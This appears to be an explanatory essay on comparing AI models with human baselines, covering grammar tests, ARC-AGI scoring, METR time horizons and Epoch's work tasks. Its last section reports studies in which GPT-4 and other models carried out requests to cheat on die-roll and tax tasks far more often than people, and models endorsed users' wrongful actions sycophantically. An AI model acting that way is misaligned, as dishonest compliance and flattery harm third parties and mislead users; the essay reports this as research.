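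- Limit people like machines. One network labelled a pattern of grey bars "crossword puzzle", which nobody would say unprompted. But the network had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from labels on the same list, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
- Fit the task to each. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small piece of a photograph, but below a certain size their accuracy suddenly collapses. Networks shown the same pieces got worse gradually, which looked like a fundamental difference. However, the researchers had chosen the pieces by testing people. When another team chose pieces by testing networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed suddenly too.

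The third principle needs some care, because a researcher who keeps adjusting the task may eventually make any two systems look alike. Firestone accepts that needing different pieces is a difference between people and networks, but considers it minor.

Fair conditions can also confirm a difference. In one experiment, networks had to learn to judge whether two shapes were the same. People could learn one version of the task from six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. People and networks had the same two answers to choose from, and the researchers ruled out people's sharper eyesight as the explanation. Firestone concludes that these networks really lacked something that people have.

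### What can make a capable model fail

Firestone wrote about vision, but language models have auxiliary factors of their own. Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds.

A test can demand an ability other than the one it is meant to measure. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model is sensitive to agreement between subject and verb. She could show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask for the number of the better sentence, or she could measure which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Models often do better on the second method. Millière and Rathkopf think the first also tests whether a model can make explicit judgements about grammar, which is a separate ability from following it.

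Another factor is a limit on how much processing a model can do before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf tested an experimental model that can go over a problem repeatedly without writing anything down. In one test sentence, someone making lamps out of glow sticks and jars needs larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of processing, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Similarly, a student might fail a sum in her head but get it right on paper.

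The remaining factor is interference, in which one process inside a model disrupts another that would have produced the right answer. Memorised answers did this in the network learning clock arithmetic. One could object that a method so easily disrupted is fragile. Millière and Rathkopf reply that researchers can isolate the working method, so the model has learned it even if its answers don't always show it. That is a good reply if we want to know what the model has learned, but someone who relies on its answers will still get wrong ones.

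Researchers who appeal to auxiliary factors risk excusing every failure, as Cohen did for people in his defence of human rationality. Anyone who blames a model's failure on such a factor should therefore show that the model does better without it.

### The nested-grammar case

In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", one subject and verb ("man" and "holds") sit between another subject and verb ("keys" and "are"). Many linguists consider the ability to nest phrases in this way central to human language. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested this ability in four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The test checked whether the models gave the correct form of each verb a higher probability than the incorrect form, so guessing would succeed half the time.

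Without "near the cabinet", the models made almost no errors on the inner verb. When the phrase was included and both "keys" and "cabinets" were plural, the models chose "hold" instead of "holds" more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

The "unlike humans" in the title came from an earlier experiment in Italian, which some of the same researchers described in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). Sixty-one psychology students read sentences one word at a time, at two words a second, and reported whether each contained an error. They often missed errors in the inner verb. On the longer nested sentences they did only marginally better than chance (p = 0.028), while the older type of network in the same study did worse than chance.

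Andrew Lampinen, who also led the study of content effects, noticed that the students had received much more preparation than the models, which were given only the test sentence. The students got instructions and 40 practice sentences at the start of each of two sessions. They saw 540 sentences in all and were told after each one whether they had answered correctly.

*Language Models as Models of Language* recounts that Lampinen repeated the test with Google's Chinchilla and put several example sentences before each question. Chinchilla then did better than the students, even on the hardest sentences. According to Millière and Rathkopf, models given examples also did well on sentences with deeper nesting than any the students had seen. Lampinen also reanalysed the students' answers and found that, even after the practice, the students seemed to perform near chance the first few times they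 met a difficult structure.

Chinchilla is a stronger model than GPT-2, so the examples may not explain all of the improvement. But GPT-3, which is also far larger than GPT-2, did no better than chance on the difficult sentences when given no examples, so the examples probably mattered.

The comparison is still imperfect, and some differences favoured the models. The students couldn't look back at earlier words, whereas a language model can draw on all of them. The students also had to find an error somewhere in a sentence, while the models only had to compare two forms of a verb. The students and the models also worked in different languages. Lampinen's result removes the evidence that people can handle these sentences and models can't, but it doesn't show that both handle them in the same way.

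The Italian study had found that a handful of units in its network kept track of whether a distant subject was singular or plural. They could track only one such subject at a time, so the network had no general procedure for nesting. The researchers suggested that people might have a similar but slightly higher limit, since almost nobody can follow a sentence with another level of nesting.

### An inflated picture of people

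Anthropofabulation is the habit of judging others against an inflated picture of people. For example, we may assume that a native speaker would handle a nested sentence at first sight. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors* (Buckner, 2021) traces that picture to introspection and to cultural traditions that present human thought as dispassionate and fully aware of its own motives.

People who think of human ability in this way tend to overlook how much it depends on favourable conditions. In some studies comparing children with chimpanzees, the children sat on a familiar adult's lap and interacted with members of their own species, while the chimpanzees interacted with human strangers from behind Plexiglas. Psychologists now generally regard such mismatches as mistakes.

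Buckner finds a similar problem in the complaint that neural networks need far more examples than people do. One example is clearly too low a count for a baby's ten minutes with a new toy, because human vision takes in at least ten images a second, or 6,000 in ten minutes, and the brain may replay the experience many times during sleep. Buckner suggests a fair total would be tens of thousands. That number is debatable, since thousands of nearly identical views teach less than thousands of different toys would.

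He also warns against words such as "genuine" and "real". Some critics have said that neural networks don't do "real learning" because real learners can justify what they have learned with formal definitions and proofs. By that standard, children don't really learn to walk or talk. A critic can also raise the standard for "real" whenever a machine meets it.

Buckner argues that any comparison between neural networks and people should use evidence about what people actually do. He doesn't try to prove that neural networks are intelligent, and he accepts that there may be good reasons to demand more of them than of people. He leaves language models for separate treatment.

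### Double standards that favour models

Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) similarly argue, in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, that some researchers apply an easier standard to models than to people. They had earlier asked 80 people and three GPT models whether individual sentences were grammatical. The people were more accurate, while the models tended to say yes and often changed their answers when asked again. Jennifer Hu and colleagues then paired each grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one and found that, for most types of sentence, the models almost always assigned a higher probability to the grammatical one.

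Leivada and colleagues object that the people had judged each sentence without another to compare it with. To put the models in the same position, they looked for a probability threshold that would separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best threshold classified only 60% of sentences correctly for one GPT-3 model and 58% for another. The models' yes-or-no answers had been right 59% and 56% of the time.

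However, a grammatical sentence can be improbable because it contains rare words. Comparing two nearly identical sentences removes this problem. Leivada and colleagues reply that people don't need such a comparison, so models that need one differ from people. They are right if the question is whether models judge sentences as people do, but the paired comparison is the better test of whether models are sensitive to grammar at all.

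People can take the same paired test as models. On BLiMP, a large collection of such pairs, GPT-2 picked the correct sentence in 81.5% of pairs, compared with an estimated 88.6% for an individual person.

Leivada and colleagues also found that Hu's team had scored the models generously. The team had told models to answer "C" for a correct sentence and "N" for an incorrect one. One model replied "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", which the team counted as a correct answer because of the final letter. They left out another reply that contained neither letter. A person would probably not get credit for the first reply. When Leivada and colleagues counted all such replies as errors, people were again more accurate than the older GPT-3 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better, though Leivada and colleagues point out that the test sentences were already online by then.

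The same disagreements arose over a test of comprehension. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023), Dentella, Günther and colleagues, including Gary Marcus, gave the same questions to 400 people and seven models. The people did better than the models, whose mistakes the researchers described as "distinctly non-human errors". In one item, Mary kissed Cleo and Alice, Cleo kissed Alice, and the question is whether Mary was kissed. The expected answer is no, because nobody is said to have kissed her.

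In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) suspected that people had done well by rereading the statements. They gave the questions to 120 new participants. Half saw each statement and question together, and the other half could no longer see the statement when the question appeared. The table shows the percentage of expected answers when people and models replied with one word.

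| Who answered | Expected answers (%) |
|---|---|
| People in the original study | 90 |
| New participants, statement still visible | 85.2 |
| New participants, statement gone | 73.0 |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 76 |
| GPT-4 | 81 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 100 |

All three models did better than people if we use the 73%. Goldberg and colleagues prefer this figure because they think reading a statement once is a more natural test of comprehension. But a model can draw on every word of the statement while it answers, so its situation was closer to that of the participants who could still see the statement. Those participants, who scored 85.2%, did better than Falcon and GPT-4, as Dentella and colleagues had found, but worse than o1.

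The match isn't exact in that version either. A model processes the statement before the question, and if it has to reply with one word, it can't reread the statement after the question, as a person can. The best solution is to report both human scores and say which ability each one measures.

The new data cast doubt on the claim that the models' errors were distinctly non-human. In all three sets of human results, people made more errors on questions about kissing, hugging and greeting, where it is natural to assume the other person did the same. The two weakest models also had particular trouble with these questions, which made up 40% of the test.

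Goldberg and colleagues argue that the original researchers marked about a quarter of the models' longer answers too harshly or incorrectly. But some of Goldberg and colleagues' own marking seems too lenient. They call one model's justification sound, although it argued that Mary must have been kissed because she was involved in so much kissing. In both disputes, each team's scoring tended to favour its own conclusion. Scoring would be more convincing if graders didn't know whether a person or a model wrote each answer, provided that people and models wrote the same kind of answer.

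### When does help start doing the task?

Examples, time and tools can remove an obstacle, but with enough help almost anything will pass a test. Millière and Rathkopf suggest calling a demand auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability under test. Having to reply with the number of a sentence meets both conditions. Other cases are harder to judge because people disagree about what the ability includes, as they did about whether letter-string analogies involve counting.

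The car-wash question is a simpler case. Telling a model to think carefully before answering gives it no information about the car, but reminding it that the car has to be at the car wash supplies the step the question was meant to test.

Retraining a model is a different kind of help. Firestone describes networks that saw a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin and called it an elephant, whereas people call it a cat. Researchers then trained a network on pictures where texture was no clue, and it learned to go by shape. This shows that such a network can learn to use shape, but not that the original network already could, just as teaching someone Mandarin doesn't show that she understood it before the lessons.

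Examples in a prompt fall somewhere between instructions and training. Chinchilla's examples may have taught it a simple trick, such as matching the first verb to the second noun. Researchers could check by giving the same examples to a program that can learn only that trick. If the program passes the test, the examples reveal too much about how to answer. Researchers could then use examples with a different structure from the test sentences, so that the trick would fail.

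The Italian students could also have picked up a trick. Their practice sentences used different words from the main test but included every type of sentence in it, and they received feedback throughout. If we discount Chinchilla's result for this reason, we should discount the students' too.

### Seven parity checks

These disputes suggest a set of parity checks to find out whether people would meet a criterion if researchers tested and scored them the same way as a model.

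1. State the criterion first. Before seeing the results, researchers should say what ability they are testing, how they will score it and what result would count as failure. Otherwise they can decide afterwards whether "comprehension" allows rereading.
2. Test people on the same items. An answer key written by experts can't replace human results. Dentella and colleagues introduced their study with seven sentences that were not part of the test, and people disagreed with the experts about most of them. "Dogs dogs dog dogs" is grammatical according to the key, but Goldberg's participants gave it an average of about 2 out of 7.
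3. Match instructions, practice, time and tools. If an exact match is impossible, researchers can test people under two sets of conditions, one more generous than the model's and one less.
4. Report the spread of human scores as well as the average. A model can beat the average and still do worse than most people.
5. Compare errors item by item. Two equal scores may come from completely different mistakes.
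6. Draw the same inference from the same failure. Someone who treats people and models differently should give evidence that they failed for different reasons, or explain why the odds that they reason were different to begin with.
7. Apply the other six checks to successes too. A model may have seen the answers in training, and a person may have guessed.

No single source sets out this list. Firestone argues for the third check, as do Millière and Rathkopf. Leivada and colleagues argue for the second when they object to calling models "human-like" without human results for comparison. The fifth extends what Goldberg and colleagues did with the questions about kissing. The first, fourth and sixth are a synthesis, with some support in this literature. Buckner's warning about the word "real" is a reason to fix the criterion in advance, and Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers infer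 incompetence from a model's failures but rarely infer competence from its successes. Reporting standards for human baselines are also relevant to the fourth.

The seventh check matters most to those who think current tests overstate models' abilities. Leivada and colleagues compare a model that matches people on one task to a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. More generally, they say that a test may be a good sign of some wider ability in people but not in models. Even perfectly matched conditions wouldn't solve this problem. Researchers would also have to check whether models that pass the test do well on the other things that people who pass it can do.

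### An invented example

Suppose researchers give people and a model a set of reasoning problems, then a set of altered versions that the same method would solve. They collect 200 answers from the people and 200 from the model on each set. The figures here are invented.

| Who answered | Original (%) | Altered (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90 | 78 | 12 |
| Model | 95 | 80 | 15 |

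A critic who saw only the model's results might conclude that it had memorised the original problems. But people's accuracy fell too, and the model's fell by only 3 points more. To find out whether chance could explain those 3 points, we need the standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary if the researchers repeated the experiment. If each answer is independent, it is

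√[(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.78 × 0.22 + 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 200] ≈ 0.048

or about 4.8 points. The difference of 3 points is smaller than one standard error, so the experiment shows no difference between people and the model.

It doesn't show that they are equal either. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −6.5 to 12.5 points, so the model's true fall could be 12 points larger than people's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, the researchers would need about 4,000 answers for each combination instead of 200.

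The result also depends on how researchers measure the fall in accuracy. Accuracy fell by 12 percentage points for people and 15 for the model, but people's error rate roughly doubled, from 10% to 22%, while the model's quadrupled, from 5% to 20%. A critic could choose to compare the relative rise in errors because it makes the model look worse, and a defender could choose percentage points for the opposite reason. This is why researchers have to set the criterion before they see the results. In this case, the difference between people and the model could easily be due to chance on either measure.

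The human average also doesn't show how the model compares with most people. If everyone got about 78% of the altered problems right, the model's 80% would be a typical human score. But the average would be the same if 60% of people got everything right and the other 40% got 45% of the problems right. The model would then have done worse than most people.

Finally, suppose there were 20 altered problems with ten answers to each. People might make about two errors on each problem, for a total of 44, while the model might get the same four problems wrong every time, for a total of 40. The model's ten answers to a problem would then be little more informative than one, and the standard error would be about 10 points instead of 4.8. The researchers would learn more from reading those four problems than from comparing the averages. The model might be missing a step that people find easy, or the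 answer key might be wrong.

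## What do human scores on capability tests really measure?

Someone who claims that a model has reached "human level" on a test is comparing the model's score with a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same test. The claim's meaning depends on how researchers summarise the human scores.

If ten people attempt the same 100 tasks and six of them solve each task, the average person scores 60%. The ten people together score 100%, because at least one of them solved each task. A model that scores 75% scores higher than the average person but lower than the group.

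You can't tell from the average alone how many people the model beat. It could have beaten all ten, if a different six solved each task, or only four, if the same six solved every task.

Real tests produce similar gaps. François Chollet began the ARC-AGI series of benchmarks in 2019 with coloured-grid puzzles like those in ConceptARC. A blog post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, cites a study in which 1,729 online workers tried version 1. They averaged 64% on one set of puzzles, but for 99% of those puzzles, at least one of the ten workers assigned to it found the solution. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on a separate private set and together solved every puzzle.

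Researchers may summarize human performance in different ways within one paper. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that helps a model learn unfamiliar games by writing programs that predict how the games behave. The paper compares the software with people on three benchmarks. On one, the human reference is 100 by definition. On another, at least one person had won each game at the first attempt. On the third, the reference is the median of the best 50 players. The paper calls the overall result "human-level", although the human reference differs on each benchmark.

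Better reporting would help readers notice this. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, developers would state how many people took a test, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers would also have to justify summarising the human results with anything other than the mean or the measure used for the model.

### What audits have found

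*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines against a checklist. It concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and models.

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 101 benchmarks that ask questions about pictures. Only 49 of the benchmark reports included a human baseline, and 28 of those gave a score without saying how many people had taken the test. One report mentioned a time limit and one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that the original studies may have been careful, but readers can't tell from the reports.

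They then measured how much such details matter. A hundred people recruited online answered questions from a pool of 960, each with two possible answers. The table shows how often they were right under four conditions.

| How long people saw the picture | When they first saw the question | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the picture | 66.9 |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the picture | 68.7 |
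| As long as they liked | After the picture | 75.8 |
| As long as they liked | Before the picture | 81.0 |

Thirteen of 20 models beat the people in the first row, but only six beat those in the last row. Kang and colleagues recommend the condition in the last row as a standard reference because it best matches how models take these tests.

People can score even higher than 81%. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, the published human score is 98.95%. Kang and colleagues' participants scored 60.6% at best, where guessing would give 50%. They had fewer answers to choose from than people taking the original test, which should have made the questions easier, but they probably scored lower because they couldn't zoom in. A model that beat 60.6% might have had a better view of the picture, so its score would be weak evidence of how well it reasons.

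Testing people can also reveal problems with the answer key. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as social situations, morality and humour. People agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On a benchmark that asks whether remarks are supportive, agreement was 45%, worse than guessing. For example, the key classes "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people gave it an average of 69 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means definitely supportive.

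A model that agreed with these official answers 90% of the time might only have learned to predict the opinions of whoever wrote them, but its developer could still report that it understands social situations better than people do.

But people can also disagree with a key because they made a mistake. One of the nine benchmarks is about imaginary worlds with unusual rules, and people agreed with its key 73% of the time. Many of those questions presumably have a correct answer that some people missed. The average of 69.7% also isn't an estimate for benchmarks in general, because Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective topics and had people move a slider instead of picking an answer.

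### What "humans can solve all of it" means

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, listed the human score on version 2 as 100%. It had tested more than 400 people and kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved. The 100% therefore describes the group, and *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports no known case of an individual achieving it.

The post estimates the average person's score from a chart in ARC Prize's technical paper. About 4.8 people solved each puzzle in the set used to rank models. Since nine or ten people tried each puzzle on average, a typical person solved about half of the puzzles they tried (4.8/9 is 53% and 4.8/10 is 48%). ARC Prize has also published averages of 75% and 60%. According to the post, the 75% seems to include many easier public puzzles, and it is unclear which puzzles the 60% covers. So "human level" on version 2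 could mean anything from about 50% to 100%, depending on the summary used.

The post considers two reasons why the average was so low. Some puzzles may have had several defensible answers, so that finding the intended one was partly luck, or the puzzles may just have been hard. Later results favour the second explanation. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning system in the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on a private set of version 2 puzzles. Such a high score would be difficult to reach if many puzzles had several equally good answers, although the rules allow two attempts, which would often be enough for puzzles with only two such answers.

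The way participants were paid may also have lowered the human average. They had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, so it made sense to skip hard ones.

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 short games. Each game has several levels, and players must work out the rules and the goal for themselves. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that ten members of the public tried each candidate game at a testing centre in San Francisco, with about 20 minutes per game. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people completed every level the first time they saw it.

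Some games that few people can finish will pass this test by luck. If one person in ten can finish a game, the chance that at least two of ten testers finish it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 26%.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games. These add up to 145 finished games in 342 attempts, or 42%. Everyone who tried one particular game finished it, while only two of 14 people finished another, called bp35. Many of the people who failed came close, though. The ten best players of bp35 all completed at least six of its nine levels.

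ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is true in the sense that somebody has finished each one. But players finished the public games in fewer than half of their attempts. The rate is probably even lower for the private games, because the foundation designed them to be harder.

### How version 3 compares a model with people

A model's score on version 3 depends on how many actions it takes as well as on how far it gets. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the person in the middle. With an even number of people, it takes the slower of the middle two. This "upper median" is the human baseline. If the baseline is *h* actions and a model takes *a* actions, where *a* is at least as large as *h*, the model's credit for the level is:

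(h / a)²

Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns a quarter of the credit for a level, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. ARC Prize squares the ratio of baseline actions to actions taken because it thinks half credit for twice the actions would be too generous to inefficient play. An unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.

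The baseline includes only people who completed the level. Suppose ten people start a game and four complete the last level, in 40, 60, 80 and 120 actions. The baseline is 80. A model that takes 80 actions would get full credit for the level, while the six people who didn't finish it would get none. Someone who matched the baseline on the first three of five levels and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A model that scores 40% could therefore be doing about as well as many of the testers, even though ARC Prize's scale puts humans at 100%.

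ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the baseline. It switched to the median after finding a level where a lucky early choice could decide who got the best result. It also raised the maximum credit for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a player who beats the baseline on most levels can make up for one poor level.

When ARC Prize released the games, four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. Scores this low mean that the models completed very little beyond the introductory levels. The squared penalty doesn't explain them, because ARC Prize ends a run once a model has taken five times as many actions as the baseline, so any completed level earns at least 1/25 of its credit. A model could score about 0.27% by completing only the first level of every five-level game as slowly as the rules allow (1/25 × 1/15).

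### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The table shows how scores rose during 2026. In the standard setup, a model can pass notes to itself from one turn to the next. In the other setup, which ARC Prize calls a "provider adapter", the model also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses long conversations so the model can continue.

| Month | Model | Standard setup (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
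|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | – |

Zeng, Wang and colleagues report the July score in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and ARC Prize reports the September scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal reports the 100% score. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports the other two November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

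OpenAI argued in July that the official ARC-AGI-3 setup was lowering its models' scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6's higher scores to keeping the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations.

*VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games, adding features one after another to see what made the difference.

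1. With the official setup, which describes each picture as a grid of numbers, it scored 13.3%.
2. Showing it actual pictures raised the score to 47.3%, and allowing more actions and time raised it to 51.7%.
3. Letting it continue a single conversation brought the score to 65.8%, and adding two files for notes brought it to 70.1%.
4. Letting it look back at any earlier picture raised the score to 94.1%. With a tool for reading exact colours, it reached 99%.

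When Han and colleagues switched back from pictures to grids of numbers but kept the other features, the model did about as well. This suggests that pictures helped most when the model couldn't easily check what had happened earlier.

It isn't obvious which setup gives the fairest comparison with people. ARC Prize says that humans and AI received "identical information", and the instructions were the same, but people saw pictures and could remember their earlier moves without writing notes to themselves. A model that keeps its earlier reasoning has something closer to ordinary human memory. The provider-adapter score therefore seems more informative about whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game.

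ARC Prize has good reason to be wary of software built specially for its games, because the score then partly measures the designers' intelligence. In its early tests, one such program raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on bp35, the game that only two of 14 people finished. The provider adapter isn't built specially for the games.

Entries to ARC Prize's competition are usually tailored to the test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, running an open model on one graphics card. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices working together. The score measures the whole system, so we can't infer from it how well the underlying model would do by itself.

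ARC Prize also reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. It evidently learned most of the games with less trial and error than the people who completed them. But only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. The human participants had limited time and earned their bonus for finishing, however many actions they took. They might have taken fewer if ARC Prize had paid them to.

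These results are hard to reconcile with the imitation claim. The models had to work out the rules of private games they had never seen, so they can't have memorised the solutions. ARC Prize had also checked that a million random actions would not complete any level after the first.

A model could still have practised on similar games. ARC Prize suspects this happened with the earlier versions of ARC-AGI. While solving a version 2 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 correctly translated the numbers in the grid into colours, although the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or say which number stood for which colour. For version 3, the foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones. Practice on the public games might still help, but a model would need to apply what it had learned to new rules, as a person would. A comparison with people who had played many similar games would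 show how much of the models' advantage comes from practice.

### Measuring tasks in human time

Human results can also define how hard a task is. The evaluation group METR measures the length of a task, usually a software task, by the time skilled people need to complete it. It then fits a curve in which a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and reports the length at which that chance is 50%, called the model's "time horizon". A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though it may finish them much faster.

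People fail some of these tasks too. In its original 2025 study, METR generally estimated a task's length from successful human attempts only. It used the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* completion times together and takes the *n*th root, so one very slow attempt affects the result less than it would affect an ordinary average.

Suppose ten programmers try a task. Six finish in two hours, and the other four give up but would have finished in eight. If the task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, it is two hours. If all ten had finished, it would have been (2⁶ × 8⁴)^(1/10), or about 3.5 hours. Leaving out the failures makes the task seem shorter, so a model that completes it gets less credit than it should.

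Adding the time that people spent on failed attempts wouldn't solve the problem, because they stopped before they finished. In the version 3 games, successful attempts lasted a median of 8.1 minutes and unsuccessful ones 5.9 minutes, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. Including the failures would make the games look quicker to finish than they are. Someone who stopped after 5.9 minutes would have needed longer than that to finish, if they could have finished at all.

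A model's failures lower its time horizon, but the estimate of a task's length excludes people's failed attempts. If skilled people succeed in only 60% of their attempts at a set of two-hour tasks, a model that succeeds in 50% is nearly as reliable as they are. A reader who sees only "50% success on two-hour tasks" would probably assume that people succeed nearly every time. Reporting the human success rate beside the time would prevent this misunderstanding.

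### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe how the research group Epoch AI gave models tests based on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the staff's standards. They argue that ordinary benchmarks often compare models with earlier models instead of people, and favour tasks that are easy to grade. In October, the two leading models averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks.

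In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task drawn from Epoch's own work. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings.

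These results are useful to anyone deciding whether to give a model such work, and the benchmark scores alone would not have shown the difference between Fable and Astra. It is harder to say how the models compare with Epoch's employees. Hong and colleagues say they evaluate AI by the same standards they expect of human work, but those standards don't show how employees would score, and good employees sometimes fall short of them. Fable's 82% is close to human performance if the same graders would give a typical employee's work 85%, but well below it if they would give 98%.

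Whether a model counts as human-level also depends on which people it is compared with. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, but they did not meet the employee standard on that task or any other.

Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so Epoch evidently had some human work to compare with the models' output. To turn the employee standard into a human baseline, Epoch would need to have employees do all the same tasks as the models under matched conditions, and then grade both sets of work blind.

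Employees would still have the advantage of knowing the organisation and what their colleagues are likely to want. A manager deciding who should do the work would be right to count that knowledge, but someone comparing how well employees and models reason would have to treat it as an auxiliary factor. They could test its effect by including skilled people from outside Epoch.

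## Should a model's conduct be judged against what people do?

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. For example, it might test whether a model will falsify a tax return if a client tells it to, whereas a capability test might measure whether the model can fill in the return.

An evaluation of a model's conduct can use human results as a descriptive baseline, which shows what people do, or as a normative baseline, which sets what is acceptable. If most drivers on a road exceed the speed limit, a driver who does the same is typical but is still speeding. Similarly, a model could behave better than most people and still not behave well enough.

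### Following instructions to cheat

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave people and models the same dishonest instructions. In the task, someone sees a die roll in private, reports it, and earns one US cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Over ten rolls, an honest person earns 35 cents on average, and someone who always reports a six earns 60.

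The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent who would report the rolls for them. Another 975 people acted as agents and could earn a bonus for following the instructions. GPT-4 acted as an agent too. In a second experiment, people earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their income, 35% of which went to the Red Cross as a tax.

The table shows how often agents obeyed a request to cheat as much as possible. The figures come from *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research.

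| Task | People (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42 | 93 |
| Tax | 26 | 61 |

Both people and GPT-4 followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time, so the difference appeared only when the request was dishonest. The wording of the requests doesn't explain the difference, because the die-roll results held when the instructions meant for people and those meant for machines were swapped. The bonus doesn't explain it either, because the money gave people a reason to comply.

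Köbis and colleagues suggest that moral discomfort discourages people, but not machines, from cheating. On the die-roll task, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of requests to cheat fully, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. These models are all from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

The researchers also tested three safeguards: a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting. They put each message in the system prompt, where a developer sets the model's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's request. Most of these reduced cheating, and the ban at the end of the request worked best. The researchers found this discouraging because someone would have to write a separate ban for every task.

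This is good evidence that these models carried out dishonest instructions more readily than people did. It doesn't follow that 42% is an acceptable rate, since an accountant who falsified that share of tax returns on request would soon lose the job.

How often people are honest also depends on the situation. When people reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest. That fell to about 75% when they gave a machine explicit rules to follow, and to about 15% when they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A developer could therefore make the same model look honest or dishonest by choosing which of these figures to compare it with.

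### Telling users that they are right

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do, counting only replies that clearly took a position.

- On requests for personal advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The paper gives the models' rate as 48% higher. It seems to mean percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%.
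- On 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The researchers had chosen posts where the forum's verdict was that the poster was in the wrong.
- On statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The human figure for the Reddit posts is 0% because the researchers chose posts where the forum's verdict went against the poster. Some readers would presumably have sided with the poster, so the figure doesn't describe a typical reader. Cheng and colleagues report that their findings hold with other baselines, including the judgements of people recruited online.

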